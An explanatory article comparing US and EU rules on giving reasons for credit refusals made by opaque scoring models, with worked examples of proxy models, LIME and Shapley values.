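Under Regulation B, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score". In its commentary, the CFPB adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must come only from the factors in that system, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For example, if "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

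These requirements are hard to meet with a proxy model, because it can match the trees' scores while relying on different inputs. A lender that took its reasons from such a proxy could name a factor that had little to do with the decision and omit one that mattered.

The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant." This is advice about readability, and lenders may give more. Four reasons may explain most of the shortfall in an applicant's score on a scorecard with ten characteristics, but perhaps only a small part of it in a model with hundreds of inputs. A lender whose fifth factor mattered almost as much as its fourth should probably disclose both, because the ban on leaving out a principal reason is firmer than the advice about length.

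Lenders must name the factors that counted against an applicant, but they need not describe how or why those factors did so. In the CFPB's example, a notice may give "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." Lenders can therefore leave out the relationships that the model has learned, which a data scientist would consider much of the explanation. This does little harm when the direction is obvious, as with missed payments. But boosted trees can assign higher risk to both very low and very high utilization. An applicant who uses almost none of her available credit and reads only "utilization" on the notice may wrongly conclude that she should use even less. The notice would probably still comply with the regulation.

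A lender that has enough data to decide on an incomplete application cannot give the missing information as the reason for a refusal. But boosting software can learn that people who leave a certain field blank default more often, and the blank is then one of the factors actually scored. The commentary does not resolve this conflict. The safest course is to check before launch whether blanks affect the score and, if they do, either ask applicants for the missing items or stop the model from using blanks as a signal.

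The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant was refused. If a rule automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must cite the bankruptcy and need not explain the model. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a gray band, where the model neither approves nor refuses, and an officer reviews the case and refuses it, the reasons must come from both the model and the review. A lender must therefore record which stage decided each case before it computes any explanation.

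### Credit reports and credit scores

FCRA applies to anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers. *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, lists what they must disclose. A lender must disclose the credit score it used, identify the agency that supplied the report, and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. It must also tell applicants that they have 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute errors in it.

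Along with the score, the applicant must receive the key factors that lowered it. The statute requires them to be listed in order of importance, and there are generally no more than four, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. Regulation B does not require lenders to rank their reasons for a refusal.

A refused applicant can therefore get two lists, one of the key factors behind a credit score and one of the reasons for the refusal. The CFPB is clear that the first cannot replace the second. Suppose the boosted trees use a credit bureau's score as one input among many. The key factors behind that score might be late payments and a short credit history, while the main reason for the refusal was that the loan was large relative to the applicant's income. If the lender copied the bureau's factors into its ECOA notice, the notice would explain the bureau's score and omit the main reason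 for the refusal.

Under FCRA, a lender is not liable for violating these notice requirements if it can show that it maintained reasonable procedures to ensure compliance. Records of how it tested the reasons it gives applicants would presumably help show this.

### The two comparison methods

The CFPB's commentary contains the closest thing American credit law has to an approved explanation method. It does not require any one way of choosing reasons from a credit scoring system, but it describes two that comply. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average for that factor, and the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The first method uses the averages for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the second uses the averages for all applicants.

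Suppose the passing score is 200 and an applicant scores 160:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Utilization | 40 | 46 | 6 | 62 | 22 |
| Age of file | 30 | 52 | 22 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 40 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 230 | 70 |

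In this invented example, people who barely pass tend to have blemished payment records and long credit histories. When the applicant is compared with them, the greatest weakness is the age of the credit file, followed by late payments. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the greatest weakness is late payments, followed by utilization and then the age of the file. A lender that gave two reasons would therefore send a different notice depending on the method, and both notices would comply.

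The first comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, because it shows where successful applicants with similar total scores earned their extra points. But it relies on a smaller group, so the averages are less stable, and the lender has to decide what counts as "slightly" above the passing score. The second comparison is easier to compute, and it can also point an applicant toward the strengths of people who passed by a wide margin.

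Since both methods are acceptable, the same refusal can have more than one accurate list of reasons. A lender could exploit this by using whichever comparison gave the less embarrassing reasons for each applicant. Choosing one comparison in advance and applying it to everyone would remove the temptation to do this and any suspicion that the lender had.

The CFPB also accepts any other method that "produces results substantially similar to either of these methods". Lenders with opaque models usually have to rely on this provision because their models do not award separate points for each factor. They must construct a number for each factor, for example with Shapley values, before comparing it with an average.

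The commentary does not define "substantially similar", and the phrase is hard to apply literally to boosted trees because the lender cannot run either approved method on them directly. It therefore has no approved results to compare with those of its own method. The lender can partly address this by running the new method on the old scorecard and checking whether it gives the same reasons as the commentary's comparison. A method that gave different reasons would be hard to defend, but even one that gave the same reasons could still go wrong on the trees, where the effect of one factor depends on the others.

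A lender might instead argue that the listed methods are only examples, since the CFPB also states that "various methods" will meet the requirements. This reading is plausible, but a lender relying on it would have to defend its method without the protection of an official example. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a July 2020 blog post, acknowledged that the two examples date from 1982 and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to current AI models.

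### The federal dispute over opaque models

In that post, the bureau said it thought uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the adoption of AI in lending, and it reassured lenders that the existing framework had "built-in flexibility". Lenders did not have to explain how a factor affected the decision, and they were not limited to a fixed list of reasons. The bureau also invited them to test new kinds of notices under programs that gave them a legal safe harbor. It wanted to learn more about how accurate explanation methods were, particularly for deep learning.

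However, the CFPB thought this flexibility might be useful for models "where the variables and key reasons are known". It did not tell lenders what to do when the key reasons were unknown, which is the difficult case for an opaque model.

The CFPB addressed that case in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022. It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, the bureau said that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

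Together, the circular's conclusion and its footnote amount to a ban on any model whose explanations the lender cannot validate. But the bureau did not identify any such model or describe an adequate test. A lender that explained boosted trees with SHAP and a critic of that lender could therefore disagree about whether the circular permits the practice.

The bureau later labeled its 2020 post "an incomplete description" of the notice requirements. The post and the circular differ less than the label suggests, because the bureau insisted on accurate reasons in both. But the bureau did change who bore the risk of an unproven explanation method. In 2020 it treated doubts about such methods as a reason to experiment, and in 2022 it expected lenders to resolve those doubts before using the model.

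After addressing how lenders find reasons, the CFPB (2024) addressed how they word them in Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's Form C-1, for example, lists an insufficient number of credit references. The bureau warned that if the real reason is not on the list, a lender does not comply by checking the closest one. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because it indicated future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods.

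The circular exposed a weakness in any system that converts model inputs into a short list of reasons. Even if an explanation method correctly identifies the input that counted most against the applicant, the lender may send an inaccurate notice because the list has no reason for that input.

Examiners also found problems with how lenders selected reasons. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, describes examinations of auto lenders, some of whose scoring models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they selected reasons, and had not validated that the selection process produced accurate results. Examiners directed them to test and validate their methods. The lenders revised their policies and submitted validation reports, which examiners were still reviewing at the time of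 publication.

Federal examiners acted on the validation requirement, but their report provides little evidence about explanation methods. The bureau did not disclose which methods the lenders had used or what kind of test it would accept, and did not report that any applicant had received a false reason. It also refers to institutions in the plural to protect their identities, so the findings may concern a single company.

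### The withdrawal of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought gave three reasons. The bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need to interpret the law. And nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were generally not binding.

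Vought described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", pending a review of each document. In the meantime, the bureau would not prioritize enforcement against firms that did not follow the guidance. He said that many of the bureau's interpretations were inconsistent with the statutes, but did not single out either circular. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists both as withdrawn.

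The lenders' trade group America's Credit Unions reminded its members in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) that guidance documents are not regulations and "do not carry the weight of law". But the withdrawal did not necessarily give lenders the clarity they had lacked in 2020. Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) titled their article *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty*. A lender that had built a testing program around the 2022 footnote lost the document that justified the expense and still did not know whether the bureau would accept anything less.

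The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. NCLC (2025) pointed out that the statutes, the regulations and the official commentary had not changed, and that the bureau could not easily withdraw commentary adopted through public notice and comment. In NCLC's view, the circulars had always been valuable for their reasoning, which lawyers could still present to a court. It noted that in 2017 the Supreme Court cited a Federal Trade Commission staff commentary on FCRA that had been withdrawn in 2011. A future director could also restore the circulars as easily as Vought had removed them.

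Both sides accept that the circulars were not law, so their practical effect depends on how much of their content a court would find in the regulation anyway. NCLC has a strong case on the accuracy of stated reasons, because the bureau was largely repeating the commentary. Even the warning against checking off the closest available reason comes from an appendix to Regulation B.

The case for requiring validation is weaker, because the regulation does not expressly require a lender to test its explanation method. The bureau inferred that duty from the requirement of accuracy. A court could well do the same, since a lender that never checks its reasons cannot know whether they are accurate. But the lender could reply that the regulation governs the notice and not the process behind it, and that the lender has broken no rule unless the reasons were wrong.

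### What still binds

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The amendment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21 and changed the rules on statements that discourage people from applying, special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, the theory that a lender can be liable for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists the same three subjects.

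The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B do not change the duty to give reasons. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) strongly criticizes the amendments but lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation that "remain untouched". The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the amending rule vacated. The notice duty should remain in force whichever side wins, because the case concerns the amended provisions.

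The amendments weaken part of the January 2025 examination report. The CFPB's examiners had also told lenders to search for less discriminatory models, but that direction depended largely on disparate impact, a theory the bureau now rejects under ECOA. The findings about notices rest on a section of the regulation that the bureau did not change.

| Requirement or advice | Source | Current status |
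|---|---|---|
| Specific principal reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | Binding |
| Reasons that accurately describe the factors scored | Official commentary | In force |
| Comparison with those who just passed, comparison with all applicants, or a method with similar results | Official commentary | In force as acceptable methods; none is compulsory |
| No checking of the closest reason on a sample form if it is not the real one | Appendix to Regulation B | In force |
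| Key factors behind a credit score that the lender used | FCRA | Binding |
| Validation of post-hoc explanations | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn; arguably implied by the duty of accuracy |
| Specific details for unusual data such as professions and purchases | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn; the general duty to be specific remains |

### State enforcement

When the CFPB withdrew the circulars, it cited the overlapping powers of the states, the Federal Trade Commission and the bank regulators as one reason for cutting its own enforcement. The law firm Steptoe thinks the 2026 rule moves fair lending risk toward state enforcement and private lawsuits without eliminating it.

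Massachusetts had already used its powers against inaccurate notices. On July 10, 2025, two months after the withdrawal, the state announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged discriminatory underwriting as well as inaccurate notices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and no court has ruled on them.

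The state alleged that employees who refused an application had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational variables used in Earnest's models, such as the ranking of the applicant's school, the type of degree, and the average default rate of the school's former students. When the true reason was missing, employees allegedly chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who could not see the underwriting model's reasons for the refusal and had to work them out.

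The failures with the menu of reasons had little to do with opacity. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people had chosen, so its reasons should have been easy to find. A lender with a readable model can still send an inaccurate notice if nobody updates the menu when the model's inputs change. A lender that moves from a scorecard to boosted trees should therefore check the menu as carefully as the explanation method.

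The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the notices violated ECOA and Regulation B, and that this made them unfair and deceptive under the state's consumer protection statute. That argument did not depend on the withdrawn circulars, and other states with similar laws could also use it. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) describes the settlement as a roadmap for how states may expect lenders to govern automated underwriting.

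Earnest accepted stricter terms than the CFPB had set out in its circulars. It must have methods to ensure that its underwriting models are interpretable, and to allow validation of "the accuracy of each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". Evidence that an explanation method is accurate on average would not satisfy the second requirement. The first is vaguer, because the settlement does not define "interpretable". That requirement might rule out boosted trees, or allow them with suitable constraints. These terms bind only Earnest, and a lender willing to fight the case might have obtained milder ones.

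The record-keeping terms may be the most useful for other lenders to copy. Earnest must keep each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction, document its algorithmic decisions for four years, and maintain an inventory of its models with their parameters and dates of use. With those records, a lender can rerun the model that decided an old application and check whether the reasons it gave the applicant were correct.

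## What a refused applicant must be told in the European Union

In the EU, a general data protection law, a directive on consumer credit and the AI Act each give refused applicants a right to an explanation for a different set of decisions. No single EU law is a counterpart to Regulation B. The data protection law is the oldest, and two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have explained how it applies to credit scores.

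### The right to meaningful information

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization for the personal data it holds about them. If the organization makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the decisions' significance and expected consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organization to provide the same kind of information without being asked, usually before an application is refused.

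The right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still express a point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

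Article 22 clearly applies to a lender that uses boosted trees to refuse applicants automatically. It is less obvious how the article applies when one company calculates a score and another decides whether to lend.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

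In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, OQ, even though it was the lender that turned her down.

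The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would generally lack the information to explain it. In the United States, by contrast, a lender must tell the applicant that the credit reporting agency did not make the decision.

MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that whether a score has this effect depends mainly on how lenders use it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it almost every time and only an input at a bank that feeds it into boosted trees with hundreds of other variables. To tell whether it owes an explanation, a bureau therefore has to know how its clients use the score as well as how its own model works.

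The ruling also leaves some doubt about scores that a lender calculates itself and passes to a loan officer. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the same reasoning should probably apply. But the lender could reply that there is no gap to close, because it already has all the information.

The court left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The German court had to determine whether a German statute validly authorized the scoring, and it seriously doubted that the statute did.

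### What the explanation must contain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

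In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The city authority in charge of enforcing the judgment then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had given CK no further information. She appealed to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert wanted it to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For a traditional scorecard, this would amount to disclosing the points table. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

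In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK, the refused applicant, had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could contest the result. Sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from explaining them, and it had to make clear which of her data it had used. If the rating it sent her differed from the one actually used in the decision, it also had to explain how it had arrived at the latter.

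The judges then suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation. The passage is closer to mentioning the method than approving it, because the judges left the decision to the national court and were discussing profiling like that in CK's case.

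The CJEU's advocate general, Jean Richard de la Tour, whose opinion did not bind the judges, thought CK should be able to check that there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He suggested that anonymized examples of similar cases might help her understand the decision. The judges did not repeat his test, but they noted that a separate part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. An applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation, but may not have a right to the evidence needed to confirm it.

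The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the outcome in advance. Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, since companies do not have to disclose their algorithms to applicants.

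### How surrogates would fare under the ruling: an analysis

The judges did not discuss proxy models or Shapley values, so how these would fare is a matter of interpretation.

A global proxy is the hardest to defend, because the ruling calls for the procedure "actually applied", and a small tree that imitates the lender's model is a different procedure. In CK's case, the company described a calculation with equal weights and sent her a good score with it, but the assessment that led to her being refused the contract apparently gave a different result. A lender would be in much the same position if it explained a refusal with a proxy that would have approved the applicant. Even a proxy that agrees with the refusal can give the wrong reasons for it. A lender could more plausibly use a proxy in the general information it gives people before any decision, as long as it said the description was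 approximate.

Attributions have a stronger claim because the lender can compute them from the model that made the decision. Richard de la Tour thought that an explanation should cover the criteria and their weighting, which sounds like a list of Shapley values. However, the EU guidelines he quoted refer to weights "on an aggregate level", and a factor with little weight on average can still decide one person's case. A list of numbers may also not be intelligible. "Utilization: 2.1 points" is concise, but applicants can't interpret it unless they know whom the lender compared them with. If the lender lists only the four largest contributions, applicants also can't tell what other data it used.

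A counterfactual fits the court's wording best. The lender can check a counterfactual, however it was found, by changing the applicant's file and running the real model again. But a true counterfactual can still leave out a lot. Suppose an applicant would have passed with either lower credit utilization or no late payments. A lender that mentions only utilization gives her no reason to check her payment record, where she might have found a mistake.

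The safest explanation would probably combine attributions with counterfactuals. The lender would list the kinds of data it used, identify those that counted most against the applicant, and describe more than one change that would have altered the result.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For loans within its scope, the new Consumer Credit Directive covers decisions in which a loan officer exercises real judgment, which the GDPR right does not. Its Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), applies whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, express a point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance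 and effects on the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment was automated, the lender must say so and explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Article 18 does not require this notice to include the reasons for the refusal, so consumers who want them have to ask.

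The lender must give the explanation even if a credit bureau calculated the score. It may then owe the consumer information that only the bureau has, so its contract with the bureau should guarantee access to that information. The article also bars lenders from using social networks as a source and from using sensitive data such as health records, so an accurate explanation could expose a breach of those rules.

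*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) covers credit of up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" schemes, but generally excludes mortgages, according to its recitals. It leaves the GDPR's rights intact. Member states had to adopt national laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The duties are therefore new, and a lender needs to check the wording of the national law that implements them.

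### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the developer must supply the information needed for it. The right applies even if a person made the final decision. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most for loans outside the Consumer Credit Directive.

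| Refusal | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | Article 86, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan, refused automatically | Yes | Yes | Probably adds little |
| Personal loan, refused by an officer who saw a score | Only if the score largely determined the result | Yes | Probably adds little |
| Mortgage, refused automatically | Yes | No | Probably adds little |
| Mortgage, refused by an officer who saw a score | Only if the score largely determined the result | No | Fills the gap |

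It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. But the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Under the Act's amended timetable, *Entry into Force and Application*, provisions without their own start date have applied since August 2, 2026.

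A refused applicant could argue that lawmakers had the chance to postpone Article 86 and did not. A lender could answer that lawmakers did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The lender's argument seems stronger, but the later date is not certain.

If a private lender is already using a system when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to that system only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that retrains its boosted trees every year on new data will have to decide whether retraining counts as such a change.

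### One refusal under both systems

Suppose a customer asks her bank for a personal loan of 10,000 dollars or euros. The bank uses only her application and its own records, so the rules on credit reports do not come into play. Its boosted trees estimate a 9 percent chance that she will default, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 6 percent. Apart from contact details and a standard statement about discrimination, an American notice could read:

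> We cannot approve your application for a $10,000 personal loan. The principal reasons are:
>
> - proportion of your credit card limit in use
> - late payments on your accounts with us
> - length of time you have been our customer

In the European Union, the bank would first send a letter like this:

> We have refused your application for a €10,000 personal loan. We based our assessment of your creditworthiness on automated processing of your data. You have the right to ask us for an explanation, to give us your point of view, and to have a member of our staff review the assessment and the decision. You can do any of these by replying to this letter or calling us. If you are worried about debt, the advice service listed below can help.

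If she asked for the explanation, the bank could write:

> A computer model estimated the chance that you would not repay the loan. It used your income, the amount you asked for, your card balance and limit, your payment record with us, and how long you have been our customer. The estimate was 9 percent, and our system automatically refuses applications above 6 percent. Your card balance, at 85 percent of your limit, raised the estimate most, followed by your late payments in March and April, and then the short time you have been our customer. If your balance had been 40 percent of your limit and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 5 percent and the system would have approved the loan. With the same balance but no late payments, the estimate would have been 7 percent and the system would still have refused. The model relies on how other customers have repaid, so it can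 be wrong about you. You can tell us if any of this information is incorrect.

A European customer who never asks for an explanation could learn less than an American one, because her first letter contains no reasons. If she asks, she learns that her card balance was too high rather than too low, roughly how far it needed to fall, and which late payments to check against her own records. The American notice includes none of this, although the bank could choose to add it.

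The two systems are much closer on accuracy. American reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and a European explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". A bank operating in both places could base all three letters on the model that made the decision, adding counterfactuals for European customers. But neither system specifies a test of an explanation's accuracy.

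## Choosing an explanation method

US and European law lets lenders choose their explanation method. The main options are a global proxy, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactuals. These methods can produce different main reasons for the same credit refusal, and the differences are easiest to follow in a model small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from two facts. U is 1 if the applicant has high card utilization and 0 if not. D is 1 if the applicant has a recent delinquency and 0 if not. The model is:

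> risk = 0.10 + 0.30U + 0.10D + 0.40UD

The last term is an interaction that adds 0.40 only when an applicant has both problems. In this invented population, 80 percent of applicants have high utilization and 10 percent have a recent delinquency, and neither makes the other more likely. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50. Only applicants with both problems, whose risk is 0.90, are above that threshold, and the lender must now explain its decision to one of them.

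Nobody needs a surrogate to understand a formula this short, but boosted trees can contain a great many interactions like this one.

### A global proxy

A linear proxy g, which a developer fits to the outputs of the opaque model f, has an intercept b and a slope w for each input:

> g(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The software chooses the values that make the squared differences between f and g as small as possible. R-squared measures how well it succeeded:

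> R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − average f)²

An R-squared of 1 means the proxy reproduces every output, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. In the example, the best linear proxy is 0.068 + 0.34U + 0.42D, with an R-squared of about 0.94.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Model's risk | Proxy's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 18% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| High utilization only | 72% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
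| Recent delinquency only | 2% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Both problems | 8% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

With a cutoff of 0.50, the proxy makes the same decision as the model for every applicant. But it gives the wrong main reason when the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has neither high utilization nor a delinquency. The proxy assigns 0.42 of the difference to delinquency and 0.34 to utilization. In the real model, her risk would fall from 0.90 to 0.20 without the high utilization, but only to 0.40 without the delinquency.

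The error arises because each slope is an average over the population. High utilization adds 0.30 to the risk for the 90 percent of applicants with no delinquency and 0.70 for the rest, which averages 0.34. A delinquency adds 0.50 for the 80 percent with high utilization and 0.10 for the others, which averages 0.42. Neither average matches the effect for the refused applicant. R-squared does little to reveal the error, because the proxy is least accurate for the 2 percent of applicants who have a delinquency but not high utilization.

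A small decision tree would do better here, because four endpoints are enough to reproduce the model exactly. But for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, a tree that captured every interaction would be too large to read.

A global proxy suits a developer who wants a quick overview of an unfamiliar model, because it needs only one pass through the data and a regression. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the average predicted risk changes with one input, also gives an overview, but it too hides differences between applicants. In the example, it would show risk rising by 0.34 with high utilization. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each applicant, so it would show the two different effects, 0.30 and 0.70. FinRegLab considers partial dependence plots suitable for developing models but not for explaining decisions to individual applicants.

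Some researchers still use linear proxies to explain individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes fitting one to a hiring system's scores and reporting how much each protected characteristic contributes to a candidate's score. The paper describes the resulting explanation as "faithful to the reference by construction", and the "reference" is the linear proxy. The explanation is faithful to the proxy, but the hiring system scored the candidate, and fitting the proxy to that system's scores does not guarantee that the two work the same way.

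### LIME

A local method tries to avoid averaging over people who are unlike the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which looks for the simple model g that minimizes:

> Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an artificial applicant and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs the explanation may use. The weight π(z) depends on the distance d between the artificial applicant and the real one, x:

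> π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

The analyst chooses the kernel width σ. A small σ gives almost all the weight to close neighbors, while a large σ gives distant cases nearly as much weight as close ones.

Suppose the analyst in the example draws artificial applicants in the same proportions as the real population. Cases identical to the refused applicant get a weight of 1. If the kernel width gives a weight of 0.5 to cases that differ in one fact and 0.25 to cases that differ in both, LIME's slopes are 0.37 for utilization and 0.46 for delinquency. With a narrower kernel, where those weights are 0.05 and 0.0025, the slopes become 0.58 and 0.50. Utilization now has the larger slope, although the model and the applicant are the same. A very wide kernel gives every case nearly equal weight and reproduces the global proxy.

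The ranking also depends on how the analyst samples the cases. If all four combinations of U and D were equally common in the sample, utilization would rank first at any kernel width.

LIME is well suited to finding obvious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The developers could see this flaw in the data without knowing exactly how much each word contributed to the prediction.

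A lender needs more precision to rank the reasons for refusing an applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear explanation of it may be faithful. An adverse action explanation also compares the refused applicant with an approved one. Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that the two may be so far apart that a straight line fitted near the refused applicant explains little of the difference.

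LIME needs little computing time for most credit models. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 artificial cases, took under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. FinRegLab finds that LIME use has declined, and that some practitioners now use it mainly as a baseline for judging other tools.

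### Shapley values

Nair and colleagues choose an approved applicant as a reference and divide the difference between that person's score and the applicant's among the inputs. This is easy if the model has no interactions, because each input's contribution is then its slope multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's, much like comparing scorecard points.

When inputs interact, the answer depends on the order in which they change. The person who has neither problem has a risk of 0.10. Adding high utilization raises the risk by 0.30, and then adding the delinquency raises it by another 0.50. In the opposite order, the delinquency adds 0.10 and the utilization adds 0.70. The Shapley value is each input's average contribution over both orders, which is 0.50 for utilization and 0.30 for delinquency. The two values add up to the full difference of 0.80, and each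 input gets half of the interaction.

For a model with K inputs, the value of input k is:

> φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. For a single reference r, the value of a set is:

> v(S) = f(applicant's values for S, reference's values for the rest) − f(r)

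This version is called baseline Shapley. The lender can use a reference group by repeating the calculation for each member and averaging the results. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) showed that several established Shapley methods amount to averages of this kind and differ only in the references they use.

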